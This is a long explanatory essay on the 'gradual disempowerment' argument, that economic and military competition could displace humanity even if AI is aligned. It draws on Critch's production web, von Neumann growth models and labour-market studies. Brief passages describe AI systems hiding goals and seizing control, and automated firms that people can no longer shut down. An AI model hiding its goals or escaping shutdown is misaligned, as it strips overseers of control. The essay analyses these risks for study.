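# Could economic and military competition doom humanity even if advanced AI is aligned?

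## What is the argument, and what would "doom" mean?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. A minority of writers on catastrophic AI risk argue that success would not be enough to prevent catastrophe. Most writing on the subject has treated failure as the main danger, with a powerful system pursuing a goal its makers never intended and nobody able to stop it. But even if every AI system did what its owner asked, companies and states would still compete. If those that rely on machines outdo those that rely on people, work, decisions and defence could pass to machines one step at a time, with somebody having a good reason to take each step. People might end up with no say in what happens to them, or without the means to stay alive.

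*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of this worry, and its title has become a common name for the idea. The economic and military core of the argument is older.

### Two senses of "aligned"

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes alignment as getting an AI system to behave well by the values of "a human, an institution, or humanity as a whole". By this definition, a system can easily be aligned with its owner but not with humanity. If a haulage firm's planning system replaces the drivers because the directors want lower costs, it is aligned with the directors, even if the drivers object.

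In this argument, "aligned AI" means AI that does what the person or organisation it serves wants, which is the kind that companies and defence ministries will pay for. A stronger definition would require AI to reliably serve all of humanity. That would settle the question almost by definition, since such AI would be unlikely to help push humanity aside. It is also unclear what serving all of humanity would involve because, as Critch and Krueger point out, people's preferences are ill-defined, changeable and in conflict.

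They also describe this gap by distinguishing single/single delegation, in which one person or institution hands tasks to one AI system, from multi/multi delegation, in which many people and institutions hand tasks to many systems. Most safety research up to 2020 dealt with the single/single case. But once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in it, its makers will want to sell copies and rival laboratories will want to reproduce it, so the world will soon have many owners and many systems. How well each system obeys does not determine what happens then. They cite as a precedent the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which grew out of interactions between competing parties' trading algorithms.

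Alignment also comes in degrees. A system may follow its owner's wishes closely on most decisions but depart from them on some, and critics of the argument suspect that it implicitly depends on those departures. Kulveit and colleagues also call economies and states "aligned" when they give people roughly what they want. It is less confusing to use "aligned" only for AI systems and to say that an economy serves people well or badly.

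### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, it runs as follows.

1. AI and robots become better or cheaper than people in nearly all roles in production and defence.
2. Competitors that keep people in those roles fall behind competitors that do not.
3. Institutions serve people largely because they need people.
4. Competitors fail to agree on limits.
5. So people lose their influence, and perhaps their lives.

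Premise 1 is a forecast about technology and cost. In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took it as obvious that human labour will be "wildly uncompetitive" at the limit of what technology allows. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Even if progress continues, the premise covers only "nearly all" roles. Whether an economy could run and grow without people, and whether people would still find paid work in it, depends heavily on the remaining roles. Competitive pressure could begin before full automation, though. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in everyday use of chatbots, predicts that people will compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later against machines working alone.

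The motive comes from premise 2. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to suffer for it, possibly becoming uncompetitive, and they expect countries that rely on people for defence to lose ground to countries that give more power to AI. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, calls the general thesis behind this military-economic adaptationism, the idea that economic and military rivalry selects which technologies and institutions last. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, he said that a group with an advantage eventually forces the rest to adopt its methods or lose resources to it. Judging the premise requires knowing why military rivalry would push people out of defence and industry, and how much of a disadvantage a competitor would face if it kept people alive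 and in charge. If the disadvantage is trivial, a humane competitor can accept it and still keep up.

Premise 3 is the least familiar of the four. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with a cup of coffee. A customer can reliably buy one, even if nobody in the supply chain cares about him or her, because farmers, hauliers and baristas all earn something by supplying it. The customer, in turn, has money to spend mainly because he or she can do useful work. If human work were no longer needed, that link would disappear, although votes, laws and property rights would remain. Politics raises a similar question about whether a state would still serve citizens it does not need. The economic case is puzzling because owners do not have to be useful to machines that obey them, so it is unclear how they could lose control if every AI serves its owner.

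All of that could be true and people could still agree on limits, since hardly anyone wants the result. Premise 4 is that they won't. That would be a bargaining failure, an outcome that every party likes less than one they could have agreed on, which raises the question of whether people could agree to stop the process. The losses named in the conclusion, "influence" and "lives", are very different, and someone who accepts all four premises can still ask whether displacement would be a catastrophe, or end in extinction.

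80,000 Hours' introductory profile *Gradual disempowerment* describes how the process could look to the people involved. A financial firm's trading AI beats the human traders, and politicians with AI advisers win elections. These early adopters feel no loss of power, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy.

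Kulveit and colleagues divide the argument differently, into six claims. Economies, states and other large social systems now serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. They do so because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they rely on human labour and thought. As they rely less on people, people's deliberate influence over them weakens too. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue it more effectively than people did. Problems in one system spread to others, as when companies turn wealth into political influence. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

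Competition comes in only after the six, as one of several reasons firms and states would adopt AI, along with efficiency and a government's wish for tighter control. The five-step argument depends on competition, which makes it more vulnerable. It fails if rivals can keep people in their roles without falling behind, or can agree to keep them there. Even then, a government that automates for convenience might gradually become less responsive to its citizens.

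### Where the argument came from

An early version is Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), in which competition among future minds could eliminate consciousness and enjoyment because neither helps a competitor to win. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, applied the idea to the economy. In his example, a company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software, each time for sound commercial reasons. An automated fund then buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other automated firms. Alexander doubted this scenario because he thought people should remain the shareholders of last resort, and that superintelligence would probably arrive too abruptly for such an economy to develop first. In June 2020,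 Critch and Krueger described autonomous corporations that together could sustain and expand an economy without people, leaving humanity with nothing to trade for influence over them. That September, Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, gave the name "value erosion" to a more general process: wherever a human value reduces competitive performance, intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice it, just as a race to build AI tempts developers to skimp on safety. In March 2021, Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* introduced the production web, a network of automated companies that supply one another and need nothing from people. Kulveit and colleagues combined these ideas in January 2025 and extended them to culture and the state.

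### How it differs from a takeover or a coup

According to the displacement argument, obedient AI systems could doom humanity even while working for a great many owners who mean no harm. Two other scenarios involve a deliberate seizure of power. In the familiar takeover scenario, AI systems acquire goals of their own, perhaps hide them for a while, and seize control once they are strong enough. In the other, a small group seizes power using obedient AI, and no longer depends on human soldiers and police who might refuse its orders.

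Dafoe calls dangers of this sort structural risks. When harm comes from misuse or an accident, somebody could have averted it by having better motives or taking more care. But it is hard to blame any one person or group for the urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change that the combustion engine brought. Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. If one company shuts down its AI, or aligns it perfectly, another company takes over the role, so a remedy has to do more than change one company.

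The three dangers would probably overlap. A country that has automated its army and most of its industry is presumably easier for a rogue AI or an ambitious general to take over, and 80,000 Hours concedes that gradual disempowerment is hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI.

### Labour, and the values that direct it

Even if machines end up doing all the work, people's wishes may still matter, and Carlsmith gives the clearest account of why. He distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When a parent hires a security guard to protect the children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent's care directs it, and the children are what is valued. Today one person often combines all three, working largely for what they see as their own benefit. AI could separate them. Everyone might have an AI assistant that earns money, and even fights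 wars, on their behalf and gives them the proceeds to spend as they like. People would be useless as workers, but their values would still direct the machines. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and problematic in many ways, but he thinks it has a sound core.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people would lose their influence once nobody needs their labour. They might keep it through ownership, law or the obedience of AI systems. The argument therefore also needs a reason why human values, or at least the people and institutions that hold them, would become uncompetitive. Carlsmith sees two ways this could happen. Competition might destroy things that every side would rather keep, as in an arms race where all parties would prefer smaller arsenals. An agreement would solve this, and everyone has some reason to want one. Or good values might be a handicap in themselves, even if nobody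 wastes anything. That would break what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use. Carlsmith considers this second problem harder, because a rival who gains from ruthlessness may not want to stop. He reads *Gradual Disempowerment* in the same way, as arguing that technical alignment removes one disadvantage of good values, the extra effort of getting AI to pursue them, but leaves other disadvantages in place.

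### What would count as doom

Researchers usually speak of an existential catastrophe. Dafoe, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines this as extinction or some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Humans could be displaced without coming close to extinction.

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose most of their share of influence. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that grows fast while the share going to wages falls towards zero. People live on dividends or government payments, and may live better than they do now. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to write the laws and even to tell them what the law is. More and more production goes to the needs of machines. They compare human culture in this scenario to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways livelier than ever but marginal within the states around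 them.

Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. They might lack necessities in a rich economy because automated businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, even while entertainment is almost free. A state that gets neither taxes nor soldiers from its citizens could treat them as a nuisance to manage. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this condition to cattle on an industrial farm.

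Extinction requires a physical cause as well as a loss of power. Critch and Krueger point to human fragility. Machines can operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars, but people need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits. If an automated industry transformed the Earth and nobody could keep it within those limits, it would probably breach one of them eventually, even without any intention to harm anyone. Critch and Krueger study only extinction, mainly because it is concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad.

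It is less obvious that relative disempowerment counts as doom. Most people in history had little say in how their rulers governed, and humanity survived. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and also permanently losing any realistic means of recovering it. A loss that lasted a century but could be reversed would not count. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think the loss might be permanent this time. Even the most brutal regimes of the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs, but an automated regime might survive such a failure. The definition has a real gap because it doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people, and a world in which a hundred owners direct all the machines still has plenty of human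 influence.

80,000 Hours says one version could look like a utopia, in which benevolent AI systems run society and people are happy. It also says humanity might one day choose to leave the future to machines it regards as worthy descendants. It worries that people could instead hand over control without meaning to, in a way few of them would endorse.

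## Could an economy run and grow without people?

Critch's production web is the most detailed story of how companies could operate without people. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives several versions, the first of which begins with management software. Competing technology companies sell an assistant that analyses a firm's cash flow, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their teams and handle some of the diplomacy between colleagues. Firms that leave these decisions to people begin to fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive.

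In Critch's scenario, the most automated firms close deals faster than anyone else and increasingly trade with one another. They work in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, plus a new "precision manufacturing" sector whose robots can build almost anything, given raw materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. One firm adapts the management software to do engineering, including upgrades to the software itself. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers have received generous retirement packages. Together, the firms now need nothing from any company outside the network.

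Few people object at this stage, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Regulators fall behind as the firms, finding human-run banks too slow, switch to digital currencies and leave auditors without a paper trail. Lawsuits fail because courts judge antitrust cases largely by how consumers fare, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the firms are working against their long-term interests, they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The story ends in human extinction, after the firms use up resources that people need but machines do not.

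The alignment of the machines in this story is doubtful. Their real objectives are opaque sets of parameters, which developers originally tuned to produce good business results. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Critics such as Christiano think that bad goals of this kind remain the main danger. But the steps up to self-sufficiency don't depend on bad goals, because the network would still form if every manager got exactly what he or she asked for.

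### What changes between the versions

Critch's version 1b starts with engineering, where coding assistants take over from engineers and sometimes from chief technology officers. Some companies use them to build negotiating software, and a tool that decides what to build next arrives later. Version 1c follows 1a until the banks come under strain. This time some banks automate and keep the firms' business, while regulators demand regular reports on what the firms spend and how society benefits. Some countries then offer looser rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or become less significant. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that this would require a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them. In a faster version, 1d, automated organisations trading in a digital currency reach the same outcome within about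 two years.

The order of automation and the role of banks and regulators vary, but in every version production and control pass from people to machines. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can lead, and the leader may change several times on the way. Somebody who wanted to keep one member of the group away from the restaurant might find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

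A process this stable probably has a control loop behind it, which corrects deviations as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. In the production web, competitive pressure plays this role. A firm that keeps slower human managers loses contracts to quicker rivals, then either automates or shrinks, and both outcomes raise the share of production that machines run. The countries in version 1c face the same pressure over regulation. Critch argues that one can predict the general direction without knowing whether managers or engineers will lose their jobs first. A remedy would then have to weaken the competitive pressure as well as give the individual AI systems better goals.

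However, the loop depends on strong competition. One reader of the post objected that nearly all the scenarios assume a large part of the economy can and does make the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may revolt. Among the industries on Critch's list, utilities are often regulated monopolies and construction depends on local permits, so the pressure to automate may be weak in two industries that the web needs to have automated.

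The autonomous corporations that Critch and Krueger had described a year earlier begin more innocently. Idealists set them up to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more transparent or efficient, and others later extend the model to mining, oil drilling and forestry, which supply the other corporations with raw materials. They think an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming would be bleak, but would threaten human survival only once it no longer needed people. It could then be "prepotent", their word for technology that changes the world at least as much as humanity does and that humanity cannot stop. They credit the idea to a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing. No single person or institution would have decided to build such an economy, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe.

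### The arithmetic

Whether a machine economy could in principle sustain itself is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose an economy makes only robots and energy, and each round of production uses up all its inputs.

| To make one unit of | Robots needed | Energy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Energy | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A hypothetical economy with no human workers or customers starts with 2 robots and 1.5 units of energy. It uses up 0.8 robots and 1.2 units of energy to make 4 robots, and the remaining 1.2 robots and 0.3 units of energy to produce 3 units of energy. The economy doubles this way every round, so it ends the second round with 8 robots and 6 units of energy.

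The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general case. His growth model gives the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output, and the mix of goods that sustains that growth. In this example, the mix is four robots to three units of energy. At that mix, production uses half as much of each good as it makes (in matrix terms, the largest eigenvalue of the table is 0.5), so output can double.

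Whether the economy grows depends on the numbers in the table. If all four were twice as large, 4 robots and 3 units of energy would produce only another 4 robots and 3 units of energy, so the economy would not grow. With the original numbers, people could take half of each round's output and the economy would stay the same size. A single input that only people can provide is also enough to cap the economy's size. Suppose building each robot also takes an hour of a technician's time, and technicians can supply 1,000 hours per round. Starting from 4 robots a round, output could double seven times, to 512, but an eighth doubling would need 1,024 hours.

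### Who would buy the goods?

In the two-good economy, the producers are each other's customers, which answers the usual objection that businesses need customers and robots have no wages to spend. The energy company buys robots, the robot maker buys energy, and each buys more every round because it is expanding. Economists call spending on new machines and buildings investment, and it keeps a factory as busy as household spending does.

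In standard economics, people absorb consumption spending and supply labour, while machines absorb investment spending and supply the services of capital. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats the two kinds of spending alike, describing both people and machines as entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he says in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. In another 2018 talk, *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, he calls it a fallacy that people are needed to provide demand.

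It is less clear why anyone would start such an economy. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade with each other forever. But he thought such a loop would form only by accident, because nobody wants endless steel and mining robots. The first companies sell to people and later ones sell to those companies, so each ultimately exists to meet some human demand.

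Owners who want to stay ahead of one another could have a reason to keep reinvesting long after households have enough goods. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), a technical study of growth without human labour, one reader asked who would be "buying a car every other day". Another replied that owners might have an arms race, or try to remake the world to fit an ideology, and that neither project has a natural limit on its cost. *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), a reply to Alexander, objects that robots cannot multiply out of control if people own the iron ore. That is true as long as the owners can enforce a refusal, but an owner in a race may be glad to let robots use the ore.

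Firms that sell to households do have a problem, because dismissed workers have less to spend. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) finds that this would only weakly discourage firms from automating. In its illustrative case, AI costs 30 per cent of a worker's wage, so replacing the worker saves 70 cents per dollar of wages. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30 per cent of lost earnings elsewhere, so each lost dollar of wages costs the industry 35 cents in sales. A monopolist would bear that whole loss, but one of ten equal competitors would bear only 3.5 cents of it and still save 70. With very many competitors, firms automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly, even though they all foresee the result.

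The basic model leaves out the owners' spending in the industry, and the effect shrinks when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add it. The model also describes a single industry that depends heavily on workers' spending. A steelworks that supplies robot factories would not lose its customers this way. Falling consumer demand could therefore make the transition painful and wasteful for many firms without stopping it, while production shifted towards goods for machines and their owners.

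### From two goods to four hundred industries

A real economy has many more inputs than robots and energy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, combined von Neumann's model with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry holds. Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and military planners later used it to study how fast industry could mobilise for war. Binder assumes that AI can do all human work and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. Under these assumptions, he finds that physical output could double roughly every year.

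*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* models an economy in which humanoid robots costing $30,000 each replace manual workers. A robot working around the clock would do about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. Computing adds little to the cost, even though estimates of how much computing a human-level worker needs span four orders of magnitude. After allowances for poorer ores, more expensive energy and construction delays, output would double every 1.2 years if factories ran as hard as they could in an emergency, and every nine months if they never stopped. Those figures assume that people consume nothing. With an illustrative amount of consumption, the doubling times are about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

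The fastest-growing economy would have far more machinery, metal and heavy industry than today's, and far fewer services. It would also need less than the tables imply, because current industrial costs include things that exist only for the staff. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* gives miners' lunches, managers' offices, driver cabs and personnel software as examples.

Such an economy could start small, without most of today's economy taking part. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models an autonomous sector that receives a steady stream of outside investment and reinvests everything it makes. If the investment is I per year and the sector's own growth rate is g, its capital after t years is (I/g)(e^(gt) − 1). More investment means more capital at every point, but the long-run growth rate is still g. If g is 0.59, which gives the doubling time of 1.2 years, investors who put in 1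 per cent of today's annual output each year would, after a decade, own capital worth about six times today's annual output.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought reached a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They assume that AI has already automated all cognitive work, and they expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which makes their manual labour more useful than ever and might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and automated factories copy themselves about once a year. In the third stage, growth becomes much faster if nanotechnology works.

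All these estimates assume that labour is automated, as *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* acknowledges. Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth, which amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, and the paper accepts that they may be right. The tables show that steel, power and machinery would not limit a fully automated economy to today's growth rates, but they contain no evidence on whether robots can do jobs such as servicing a blast furnace.

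### How near is it?

The robots available today could not run the production web. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and the robots could do so little useful work that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Industrial arms are useful, and manufacturers make many more of them, about 570,000 a year, but production takes around eight years to double. Most of the 33 million wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners.

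Factories that make robots also still need people. RoboFab, the American company Agility's humanoid factory, makes between 150 and 500 robots a year. Agility aims to make 10,000 a year there with a staff of 500. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. Most of the work doesn't require advanced skills, so training is unlikely to cause much delay. But robot factories with thousands of workers would still depend on people, unlike Critch's network.

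If robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China even with unlimited funding, and often more than two years in the West. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* counts one robot working around the clock as roughly four full-time workers, so 10 million robots would do the work of about 40 million people, a small fraction of the billions who do physical work.

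These forecasts assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building more robots, the process that drives growth in von Neumann's model. Denain and Rivière expect this process to matter only after the first few waves of production. Binder is more optimistic. He expects factories to make tens of millions of robots of all kinds a year within a few years of AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. But he thinks overall production would take several years to double the first time, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few of the machine tools that automation requires. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two. More people might work in factories during the boom than before it.

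### Which bottlenecks would keep people necessary?

A shortage of a material such as copper would slow a machine economy but, unlike a shortage of a human skill, would not give people work in it. The ore that miners dig has fallen from about 2 per cent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent today. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, the figure would fall to nearly 0.15 per cent, and copper mining would need about 3.3 times as much capital for each tonne of metal. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is a tighter limit, since building up four times today's capital would nearly exhaust it. Binder thinks an economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

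Specialised parts are a better case for the sceptics. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that current output of two types would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every supplier sold only to robot makers. Such gears would hardly show up in a national table of dollar flows, which averages over everything an industry makes. But reducers don't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip-making, and a surge in demand could plausibly raise supply ten- to thirtyfold by 2030. If so, the shortage would delay a machine economy by years rather than decades.

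Chips are a harder case. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* had expected cutting-edge chip-making to be the main obstacle because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. The study's author replied that chips make up too small a share of the necessary capital to hold back growth, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by expanding the industry further, but conceded that a broader sector in the tables might hide a bottleneck. Expertise may also be scarcer than money. A new production line needs people who can install and calibrate delicate equipment and work out why it fails, and even for cars and robots this usually takes longer than putting up the building. If much of that knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced engineers, an AI may have to learn it on the job. The United States faced this problem when it built a synthetic rubber industry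 from almost nothing in four years, despite wartime urgency and government money.

Binder answers that a few tasks machines can't do would matter less than people suppose. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that they can learn the remaining task. A redundant accountant can probably learn to load a truck, but few could quickly learn to repair a lithography machine. If output doubles annually, twentyfold growth takes little more than four years. The shortage of people with the remaining skill would then limit the economy again unless machines could do the task by then, as Binder expects.

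Such bottlenecks would make a few people extremely valuable. A machine economy that depended on ten thousand chip engineers would have to keep them content, but it would need nothing from the rest of humanity.

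## Would people still find paid work?

An economy that could run without most people might still employ them. Employers hire anyone whose work brings in more than it costs, and that might still include people even if machines are better at every job, because the better worker is not always cheaper. The economist David Ricardo explained the principle in 1817, when he described how two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Economists call it comparative advantage, and it is their strongest reply to the premise that AI and robots will become better or cheaper than people in nearly all roles.

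### Comparative advantage and its limits

Suppose a surgeon types faster than anyone else in her hospital. She still hires a typist, because every hour she spent typing would be an hour away from surgery. The typist is worse at both jobs but gives up much less by typing. Similarly, a company with a limited number of AI systems does best to use them where they outperform people most, and to pay people to do the rest. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common comparison of people in such an economy to ants. On this view, even ants might have something to trade, because an AI that did their work would have to leave other work undone.

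Comparative advantage protects people's wages only while machine time is scarce. Suppose an AI does in one hour what a person does in one hour. If an hour of the AI's time earns $50 in some other use, an employer who gives it the person's job loses that $50, and so can afford to pay the person up to $50 instead. Now suppose copying makes such AI plentiful, and the price of machine time drops to $0.50 an hour. No employer will pay a person more than $0.50 an hour for the same work, although the person needs $2 an hour to live. Comparative advantage still holds, and the person can still find a job at $0.49 an hour. Working horses probably kept a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but their work no longer covered the cost of feeding them.

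More generally, the ceiling on an hourly wage is the price of an hour of machine time multiplied by the number of machine hours needed to do an hour of human work. If the AI needed only six minutes to do a person's hour of work, the ceiling would be $5 while machines were scarce and rented for $50 an hour, and 5 cents once they were plentiful and rented for 50 cents an hour. Korinek (2021), a set of slides, likewise concludes that where machines can replace workers, the cost of using a machine sets the wage, and a living wage may become impossible to earn in the market.

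People could still need $2 an hour to live in a world of 50-cent labour, because cheap labour wouldn't make everything cheap. Bread would cost less if machines farmed, milled and baked for almost nothing, but it also takes land and energy, and machines can't make more land. Data centres, solar farms and robot factories would compete with people for sites and power, and their owners could easily outbid someone on a capped wage. In the long run, Korinek expects the gains from higher productivity to go to whoever owns land and energy. Everyone else might find manufactured goods very cheap and still be unable to pay the rent. Even without a famine, the population might shrink because couples who can't afford a home have too few children to replace themselves.

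### From scarce machines to plentiful ones

The 50-cent example leaves out the transition, which Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task people can. They break all work into tiny tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine would need for each. As computing improves, machines can do more of the tasks. In their model, a surplus of one task can't easily make up for a shortage of another, so people's work stays valuable as long as only they can do some of the tasks.

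Automation then pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the remaining human tasks, but it also pushes wages down by crowding displaced workers into fewer tasks. The net effect depends on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers. If machines can do a share Φ of all tasks, labour stays scarce only while the ratio of capital to labour is above Φ/(1 − Φ).

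Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour and with machines able to do 61 per cent of tasks, which gives workers 66 per cent of all income. With that much capital, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82 per cent of tasks, a threshold that would rise to 90 per cent with twice as much capital. Beyond the threshold, some people have to take jobs that machines can also do, and competition brings everyone's pay down to what a machine earns for the same work, which with these parameters is a little over a third of the starting wage.

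They simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Tasks machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Another 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

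In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year while wages stay flat. In the more hopeful fourth scenario, machines take over many jobs at once, but a long tail of harder tasks remains, and after some years enough capital accumulates to make labour scarce again.

Two extensions of the model change the result in opposite directions. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, with a tenth of all income going to its owners, wages eventually fall to the machine level even under business as usual. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. When they instead let machines automate research, new technology makes everyone's work more productive and wages start rising quickly again, though labour's share of income keeps falling. They think both forces are likely to operate but have no model that combines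 them. They also expect that, if skills differ, a shrinking group of workers will earn more and more while most people earn only the machine-level wage.

### Employed, but not needed

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about pay but less optimistic about how much people would matter. He assumes that computers could do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that this power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands or becomes ever more valuable, but it can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work.

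Restrepo explains why Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage wouldn't reserve bottleneck work for people. People can supply only so much work. If growth depended on a job that only they did, the output of that job would stay the same while everything else became more plentiful, so it would soon be profitable to have machines do it too. Comparative advantage doesn't require both trading partners to specialise completely. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country can make both goods and set their relative price.

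In Restrepo's model, a worker who competes with machines earns the value of the computing power the work saves. Workers in the remaining human jobs earn less than it would cost to automate those jobs. Either way, pay stops keeping up with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, about 10^21 for the world's computers in 2023, and as many as 10^54 in the long run. By those figures, all the computers of 2023 could match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, which would make machine time very scarce. But an AI can probably do most jobs without imitating a whole brain, and at 10^54 the contribution of eight billion people would be negligible.

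Even so, Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as in a world without AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone where nobody used AI, produce things the old way and earn what they used to. The argument works only if the group can take the resources it needs with it. If land or energy is scarce, the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo accepts this but expects AI to increase the supply of such resources too.

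Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, note that he compares full automation with none. Today's workers already benefit from machines that do part of the work and make human labour more valuable, so full automation could leave them worse off. Korinek and Suh's equations support this. In their main model, the wage after the collapse equals the wage in an economy with no machines. Workers could therefore be no worse off than if nobody had ever automated anything, but earn only about a third of what they earn now.

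Thompson and colleagues also expect the transition to be slow. The performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. They also cite a study estimating that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. However, their own figures give a reason to doubt that progress in chips will determine how fast the transition happens. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, whereas more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

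### Why firms that foresee the harm would still automate

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model, the prospect of losing customers hardly deters firms from automating, because each firm keeps all the wages it saves but shares the lost sales with its rivals. Each firm therefore keeps automating until the wages saved on the next task, minus its small share of the lost sales, no longer cover the cost of fitting AI into that task.

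Take the earlier case of ten equal firms, where replacing a dollar of wages saves 70 cents but loses 35 cents in sales. Suppose that, per dollar of wages, the cost of fitting AI into a task rises from almost nothing for the easiest task to a dollar for the hardest. Each firm will automate 66.5 per cent of its tasks, although all ten would earn more if they all stopped at 35 per cent. Foresight doesn't help, because a firm's best choice is the same whatever it expects its rivals to do.

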